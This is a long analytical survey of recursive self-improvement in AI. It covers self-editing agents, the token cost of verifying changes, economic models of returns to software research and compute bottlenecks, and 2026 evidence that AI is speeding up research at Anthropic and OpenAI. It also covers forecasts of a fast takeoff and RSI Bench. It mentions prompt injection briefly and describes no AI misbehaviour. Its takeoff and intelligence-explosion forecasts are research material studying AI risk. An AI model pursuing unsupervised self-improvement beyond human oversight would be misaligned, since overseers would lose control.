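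A fair test of whether a descendant edits code better than its ancestor has to start both from the same code and give them equal compute budgets. The starting code matters because versions inherit their parents' code. A version's offspring may do well because they began with good tools, even if their parent was poor at editing. The Huxley–Gödel Machine rates a version by how well its descendants perform, so its ratings can't separate the parent's editing skill from the tools it passed on. The budgets have to match because a descendant that writes five candidates for every edit and keeps the best could win just by using more compute.

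Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on the Darwin Gödel Machine. They had the original agent write every modification, so the agents it modified could improve but the editor couldn't. According to figures that Li and colleagues collected, this version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, reaching 39%. The full system, in which improved agents also did the editing, gained another 11 points and reached 50%. New versions were also more likely to still be able to edit code in the full system (51.3%) than with the fixed editor (32.5%).

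This is good evidence that the descendants were better editors than their ancestor, but the ancestor was easy to beat. Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately started with a simple agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing whole files. A better editing tool was bound to help it edit its own files. A sophisticated agent has fewer such gaps to fill. Improved agents may also use more computing per edit, so the same number of edits doesn't guarantee the same amount of computing.

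Weco ran the most direct version of the test. During the eight-day run, its production agent wrote all 99 rewrites of the inner agent. The agent doing the rewriting never changed, so the run wasn't strictly recursive, although Weco calls it that. Srikanth and colleagues therefore gave the rewriting job to the best inner agent from the first half of the run and compared it with the production agent in what they call an "ignition test". Each completed three runs of 50 steps, and both started with the same inner agent to improve.

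The average final grades were 0.780 for the descendant and 0.782 for the production agent. The descendant got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the production agent took about 40, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to show that the descendant was really faster. Final grades may also be a poor way to compare the two agents. If 0.78 is about the best the inner agent's language model can do on these tasks, a better editor would get about the same final grade.

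Lee and colleagues' model wrote better plans after one round of training, which is another sign that a system can become a better improver. SICA used its best version to do the editing, but had no comparison in which the original agent continued to do it. The model that edited its own weights hasn't been tested this way at all. So the evidence that self-editing produces better editors comes mainly from one system with a weak starting point, and the best-designed test was inconclusive.

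### What it costs to check a change

Srikanth and colleagues say a decisive ignition test would be prohibitively expensive. At each step, the outer agent must write a new inner agent and run it on a whole set of research tasks, and testing an agent costs far more than writing it.

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures all the tokens that an agent spends on improving itself, including those spent on changes it later rejects, and calls this total the tax. It compares six ways of running an agent, five of which update the agent's notes, skills or scaffold as it works. The experiments used two language models and two sets of tasks, 105 in software repositories and 89 on the command line.

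Three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, test changes before adopting them. All three used more tokens to improve themselves than to do their tasks, and testing accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the self-improvement tokens. With one model, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, compared with 182 million to do the 89 command-line tasks.

The researchers compared these methods with something much simpler. After every four tasks, the agent revised a short note about what had gone wrong in the ones it had failed, and it used the note without testing it. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the command-line tasks:

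| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 69.7% | 186 |
| Short note, no testing | 78.7% | 215 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 606 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 899 |

Across both models and both sets of tasks, the note matched or beat the accuracy of the three token-heavy methods and used about two-thirds fewer tokens on average. Many of the accuracy differences are tiny, and the note and Meta-Harness differ by only one task in the table. The command-line tasks were also run in only one order, but the token saving is much too large to be due to chance.

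Short sequences of tasks also put methods that use many tokens to find improvements at a disadvantage, because it can take many tasks for an improvement to save as many tokens as were spent finding it. Meta-Harness spent 578 million tokens on improvement in this setting, but used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note. If it stopped looking for improvements and kept that saving, it would make up the difference after about 1,700 tasks. A company whose agents handle millions of tasks would reach that point quickly, but a laboratory running a few dozen large experiments would not.

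Small improvements are especially expensive to confirm. Suppose a system compares two versions on separate random tasks and wants the true difference d between their success rates to be twice the typical error. When both succeed about half the time, each version needs roughly:

number of tasks = 2 / d²

Confirming a 10-point improvement takes about 200 tasks per version, but confirming a 2-point improvement takes about 5,000. Each time the gain halves, the testing needed quadruples. So if a system makes the large improvements first, later edits take more testing to confirm, even when they are no harder to find.

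Better test design can save a lot of this work. Fan and colleagues ran the edited and original models on the same problems with the same random seeds, which removes much of the variation between tests. The Huxley–Gödel Machine tests an agent on one task at a time, so it can stop testing versions that do badly. The untested note avoids this work altogether, but an agent can safely skip testing only when a bad change does little harm and is easy to undo.

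None of these self-editing systems changed the procedure that trains its language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues expect that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because training a model takes a lot of computing power.

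## Does a better system improve itself faster, or do returns diminish?

A system can become a better improver and still slow down, because improvements may get harder to find faster than its skill at finding them grows. Nick Bostrom expressed this in *Superintelligence* as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. At first people supply most of the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, optimisation power rises with the system's own intelligence, so the pace of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if it falls, growth is faster still. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, doubling the system's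 intelligence also doubles the effort each further unit takes, so the system could improve itself without any people and still progress only at a steady pace.

Yudkowsky put this question in economic terms, asking what returns an AI would get on cognitive reinvestment, which means using its added intelligence to improve itself further. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can measure those returns directly. Economists who study AI mostly measure software efficiency instead. If a better algorithm lets a laboratory reach the same performance with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled.

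### Where the threshold comes from

The returns parameter, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If efficiency A and cumulative effort E both start at 1, then:

A = E^r

Doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. So:

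time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

When r is 1, the extra work and the extra workers cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. If the first doubling takes 12 months, small differences in r soon matter a great deal:

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 40 months |
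| 1.47 | 0.8 times as long | 54 months |
| 1 | The same time | 10 years |
| 0.76 | 1.25 times as long | 33 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 1,000 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the 0.8 case, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, which adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. In the 1.25 case, the total time grows without limit and progress keeps slowing.

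Real growth would not continue to infinity. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching effective limits, which is 20 to 53 doublings. Delays would probably slow growth before then. In the 0.8 case, the 20th doubling would have to take about five days, but a laboratory has to train a new model before it benefits from most software improvements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added this training time to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which lowered the model's estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

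The threshold also matters less for a fast takeoff than its prominence suggests. It determines whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down, but not how fast progress is at the start. A large initial speedup could therefore produce a year of very rapid progress without any self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that automating research lets a laboratory achieve the first doubling in one month instead of 12. Even with r at 0.76, where each doubling takes longer than the last, six doublings would take about 11 months and make software 64 times as efficient.

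### Estimates of r

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07.

Other researchers have used data from different parts of computing. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gave a range of 1 to 4 in 2025. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers as a measure of research effort. The researchers behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had earlier studied computer chess, among other software. Tadepalli collects these figures:

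| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

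Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but four of the six ranges extend from below 1 to above it. The data behind the estimates are also poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which were inspired by computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

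Estimates of efficiency growth disagree even more. Tadepalli's four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which would put r between 0.1 and 1.4 with the same figure for staff growth. The lowest estimate comes from a study that attributes most of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help more as models get larger, and only about 2.6-fold to changes whose benefit doesn't depend on size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* draws the same distinction, and gives layer normalisation, which stabilises a network's internal signals, as an example of an improvement that works at any size.

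This distinction could be decisive for a loop with a fixed stock of chips. If past algorithms helped mainly because developers kept training larger models, then historical growth overstates what better software can do on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough computing power to use them, however good the automated researchers' discoveries are.

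Tadepalli also argues that r combines two kinds of progress that can't replace each other. Efficiency gains provide more AI labour for tasks AI can already do, while capability gains let it do new ones. A million copies of a weak model may never match one excellent researcher, but a fixed number of excellent AI researchers would slow down as ideas got harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 on both kinds of progress.

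He estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. He bases the capability figure on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations depend on his choice of ranges and leave out the computing power that experiments need.

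Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much a better model has to help with research. They set r at 1, so one doubling of efficiency is enough to produce the next only if it doubles research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For research effort to double, each point must therefore raise research productivity by roughly 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI after models had improved by 16 points, which is about 9% a point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5.

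By this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they also think the gain per point is rising. Early models hardly helped with research, so the average gain from past models can't show how much the next one will help.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

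The derivation above assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, which may not hold if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. If computing contributes that share of what research produces, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises research output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). This divides the effective r by three, so their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

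Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Above 1, they can keep increasing output by themselves, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Between zero and 1 they help for a while, but the gains approach a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to a σ of 0.83. If researchers and computing have equal weight, the formula is:

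speedup = (½ + ½ × N^−0.2)^−5

If N, the factor by which the number of researchers grows, were 1,000, research would speed up about tenfold. Unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed it up only about 30-fold, and if σ were 0.5, they would only double its speed.

A ceiling of 30 times on the speedup would rule out infinite growth, but a year's progress would still take only 12 days. Bottlenecks rule out a fast takeoff only if the ceiling is low, and researchers have barely begun to measure the number it depends on.

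In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. Treating computing as a single quantity, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means computing and researchers easily replace each other.

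They then measured computing by how many experiments it could run on models near the size of the best ones. The best models had grown so much that each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. On this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Data from the same companies and years can therefore support either a possible explosion or almost no speedup, depending on how computing is measured.

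The data can't settle which is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs used only 10% of the computing for research and development. The second result is especially sensitive to the assumption of a fixed ratio, which implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

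Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a laboratory can reliably predict the results of a large run from one a thousandth of its size, it can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change σ. But AI systems that kept getting better at such predictions would keep easing the shortage of compute. In Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, curves fitted to early results predicted later ones well, though simple comparisons of short runs could be misleading.

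Reward training mostly tightens this constraint, because it uses a lot of computing to get a little information from each verdict, and those chips can't run other experiments meanwhile. Self-modification could loosen it by making the software that runs experiments more efficient, as AIDE² did when it shortened its prompts. But changes to the learning procedure need training runs to test them, so the most valuable modifications also take the most computing. Companies can also loosen the constraint by using revenue from better models to buy more chips, though building data centres takes far longer than editing software.

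### The part that AI can't do yet

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job goes about nine times as fast. However fast AI gets at that 90%, the overall speedup can't exceed ten times, because the other 10% takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 95% of the work, the limit is 20 times. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that taste, creativity and bureaucracy could make up the remaining 5%.

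The share of research that is automated can grow, and going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the speedup from tenfold to 100-fold. Researchers can also often use more of one kind of work to make up for less of another, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs every task in a fixed proportion. With Tadepalli's middle estimate of how far research tasks can substitute for one another, automating 90% of them would allow a speedup of up to about 370-fold, given unlimited AI labour.

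His calculation of how quickly AI will take over the rest is less convincing because it sorts research tasks only by how long they take people. A short task can be hard to automate if nobody can define success. For example, deciding which of two strange results deserves a follow-up may take a person an hour, but it could remain a human job even after models can complete month-long programming projects.

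In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because friction grows as laboratories add more agents and computing. Some of that friction arises because models are good at optimising single measurements, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

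Copies of a model also tend to have the same ideas. Suppose a model is equally likely to propose any of 100 ideas. A hundred independent copies would produce about 63 different ones, and a thousand would produce nearly all 100, so ten thousand would add almost nothing. People have trouble directing so many agents, too. Lambert says a researcher gains a lot from running three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

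He also expects politics to slow progress, though he considers this a smaller problem, because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars of computing. A reader on Interconnects asked whether these frictions are permanent or will fade as models get better at dividing up research. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that some will fade, because their model learned to divide tasks among its own copies and check the results. Lambert's point about balancing many goals at once is harder to answer, because most of the loops that have improved so far were optimized for a single score.

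Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing for that process, the total would fall only by half. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress at a laboratory could therefore accelerate rapidly for a few months, with measurements that look just like the start of an explosion, and then slow down once its agents had made the easiest improvements.

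Reward training probably makes the growth spurts sharper, because it improves models most on work with a reliable checker and leaves the rest to people. It can also make copies of a model more alike. Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts, which would be a disadvantage for a laboratory with ten thousand agents. Self-modification can instead make attempts more varied. AIDE² learned to divide its attempts among five strategies, so extra attempts were less likely to repeat earlier ones.

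### Who supplies the tasks and the data?

A self-improvement loop with enough chips and no people in it would still need data to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement about how hard that data will be to get. Tom Davidson expects automated researchers to invent algorithms that learn from far less data. Humans already learn this way, since a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A system using such algorithms could train mostly on tasks it made itself and use a small amount of real-world data to check that its skills carried over.

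Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, replies that much of the data an AI researcher needs doesn't exist. People learn to manage large computer clusters or dozens of research projects through years of experience, and write little of it down. He thinks it would take months to collect enough data even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work. The first attempt to train on the data would probably fail, and further delays could stretch a takeoff over several more years.

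Davidson's example shows that learning from little data is possible, but not that automated researchers would quickly find out how to do it. The comparison is also imperfect because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Reed's argument is strongest for skills that depend on the physical world or on large organisations. It is weaker for designing algorithms, where an AI can run experiments to produce data that no person has had.

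The estimates of r are harder to use if most past progress in AI software came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that it did, and point out that some of these gains can happen only once. After a laboratory has filtered the bad pages out of its training text, filtering again achieves little. Data for reward training is easier to keep producing, and AI can help make it.

At present, though, people make much of the best training material. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training tasks for leading AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits production. To train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and there are few of them. He warns that trying to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".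 Models working without people can also produce bad tasks, as R-Zero's invalid mathematics problems show.

Reward training needs more data as a model improves, because the model learns nothing more from tasks it has mastered. In mathematics and programming, the model can help by writing new problems for a checker to verify. Self-modification would ease the shortage much more if a system found a learning procedure that needed fewer examples, since every later model could use it to learn more from each existing task. But teaching a model to find such a procedure may require examples of successful research into learning procedures, each of which can take a team months to produce.

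## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Most estimates of the returns to AI research come from years when people did nearly all of it. AI now writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments at the leading companies, so researchers can look for a speedup instead of predicting one. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is making AI research faster, perhaps much faster. But most of that evidence comes from the companies, and it mainly concerns models that help human researchers rather than models that improve themselves.

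### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, by May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

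The extra code also includes work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, but the company didn't save that time if nobody would otherwise have done the work. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by much less than eightfold, since coding is only part of research.

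Anthropic also gives each new model the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs are now 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all had the same task. The task also has a quick, exact checker, and reward training works best on tasks of that kind.

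A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The expected results ranged from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 90%, reaching 75% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

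The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Two people working 40-hour weeks would also have put in only about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic also has some evidence about judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's 64% of the time. All the human choices in this set had gone badly, so the 64% doesn't show better-than-human judgement. On 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. If good and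 bad human moves were equally common, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be rated higher roughly 42% of the time.

### An estimate with most of the evidence missing

None of these figures measures how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 trying to find out, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, computing use and staff numbers, but didn't try the unreleased models.

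Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The part of the case that outsiders can examine relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each model from when it became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

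That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the larger uncertainty about the scale itself. This kind of index has no natural unit, so comparing ten points of progress near the top with ten near the bottom requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

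The newer internal models make it hard to argue that progress made a single jump with Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum commenter dprkay (2026) replotted the chart and found that a jump also fits quite well if the later line is 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, which would be a smaller acceleration than METR's.

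On the benchmark evidence alone, the true figure could be close to 1. METR's greater confidence comes largely from evidence that it can't show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a competitor would benefit from a chart showing which training method had suddenly started to work, but readers still have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

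### Who or what caused the acceleration?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Its staff confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, judged that causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and then made a subjective estimate of AI's share of what remained. The figure doesn't come from an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for the estimate. Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

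The interviews suggest that AI might help by making it practical to run more experiments. One researcher said that people used to skip some because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing.

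Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the company might already have passed twofold. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

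### From a doubling to a forecast

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speedup for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because developers use more computing and find better algorithms. If each had supplied half of past progress and computing kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that these two are about equally important, and uses a formula in which research output is proportional to the square root of labour when computing is fixed, so tripling output takes nine times the labour.

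The same arithmetic gives very different answers across the range that METR considered plausible:

| Overall pace of progress | Progress needed from algorithms | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra estimates that a doubling would take four to nine times as much labour, allowing for other plausible inputs. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and so needs ever more labour to sustain. A tenfold gain would be like giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes, which is more than giving them ten assistants. Cotra notes that ten is close to the 12 in the staff poll, but this is only weak support because METR gave that poll little weight.

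The calculation bears on the argument about computing bottlenecks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited researchers would only double the pace of algorithmic progress. But in the table, an overall pace of 1.7 times requires algorithms to progress 2.4 times as fast. If AI labour really has produced an acceleration that large, computing must be less of a bottleneck than that elasticity implies. METR's figures are too uncertain to establish this, but they are some of the first direct evidence on a question that couldn't be settled with the historical data.

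Cotra extrapolates further that if better models speed up research, which then produces better models sooner, the acceleration could compound and lead to superintelligence within about a year. She calls this extrapolation naive. It assumes that the measured doubling is real, that AI caused most of it, and that each further improvement keeps raising research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

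The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (Eighty per cent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest-progress version of their model had put the chance of reaching 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%.

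They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that developers don't deliberately slow down much.

They used several methods. In one, they assumed that research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, keeps improving at its recent rate without further acceleration from automation. This gives July or September 2027. Extending the growth in staff's own estimates of their speedup gives mid-2028. In the most elaborate method, they started with their existing model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those futures is February 2027, or later if the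 model must also match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods use Anthropic's data. If the true speedup is 1.3 instead of 2, the new forecast loses much of its support. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that their model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. Discarding the simulations that failed to predict the surprise is a sensible first response, but it won't fix the model if its structure is wrong.

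### What OpenAI's figures add

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents were doing three days' work for every day its researchers worked. But this figure counts every eight hours of agent running time as a day's work, whether or not the agent produces anything useful.

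Long Yue (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI said agents weren't responsible for the whole rise in experiments, because its computing supply had also grown considerably. OpenAI also said that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output, and it expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures of activity.

The November figures varied by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. All of these tasks are part of AI research, so the overall speedup depends a lot on how much time each kind takes.

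In a forum comment, Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI's data should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. If AI were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a similar speedup at a close competitor.

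The objection has some merit, and it fits the view that computing power limits research once code is abundant. But a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could learn more by running better experiments, even if it didn't run more of them.

OpenAI also shows a sign of acceleration that the count of experiments doesn't capture. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code that the models hadn't trained on. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The later trend covers less than a year, and gains in predicting OpenAI's code may not extend to everything else. Still, such a large change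 in text training would be hard to explain if nothing at OpenAI had sped up.

The writer Ramez Naam makes a different objection, aimed more at the forecasts than at METR's estimate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real use with the length that benchmark trends imply. The benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was widening. Real tasks are messier than test questions, so an agent that does a day-long benchmark task may struggle with a much shorter job in a real codebase. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so both findings could be right, but the gap is a bigger problem for forecasts that treat benchmark ability as the ability to run a research programme.

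### How well do agents do research unaided?

A test in which AI agents work alone can separate what AI contributes from what people do, which is hard to do from a company's records. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes one such test, which Scale AI released on 2 December 2026. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data, designing a network and making a model run more efficiently.

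Each task begins with a working solution. An agent has up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or the equivalent, and can run experiments and check its progress as often as it likes. It then submits a method, which the graders run on a hidden test. The score is the share of the gap between the starting solution and the best possible result that the agent closes:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best possible result − starting result)

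If the starting solution gets 11% of problems right and the agent's gets 74%, the score is 63/89, or about 71%. An agent that makes the solution worse gets a negative score, and an invalid submission gets zero.

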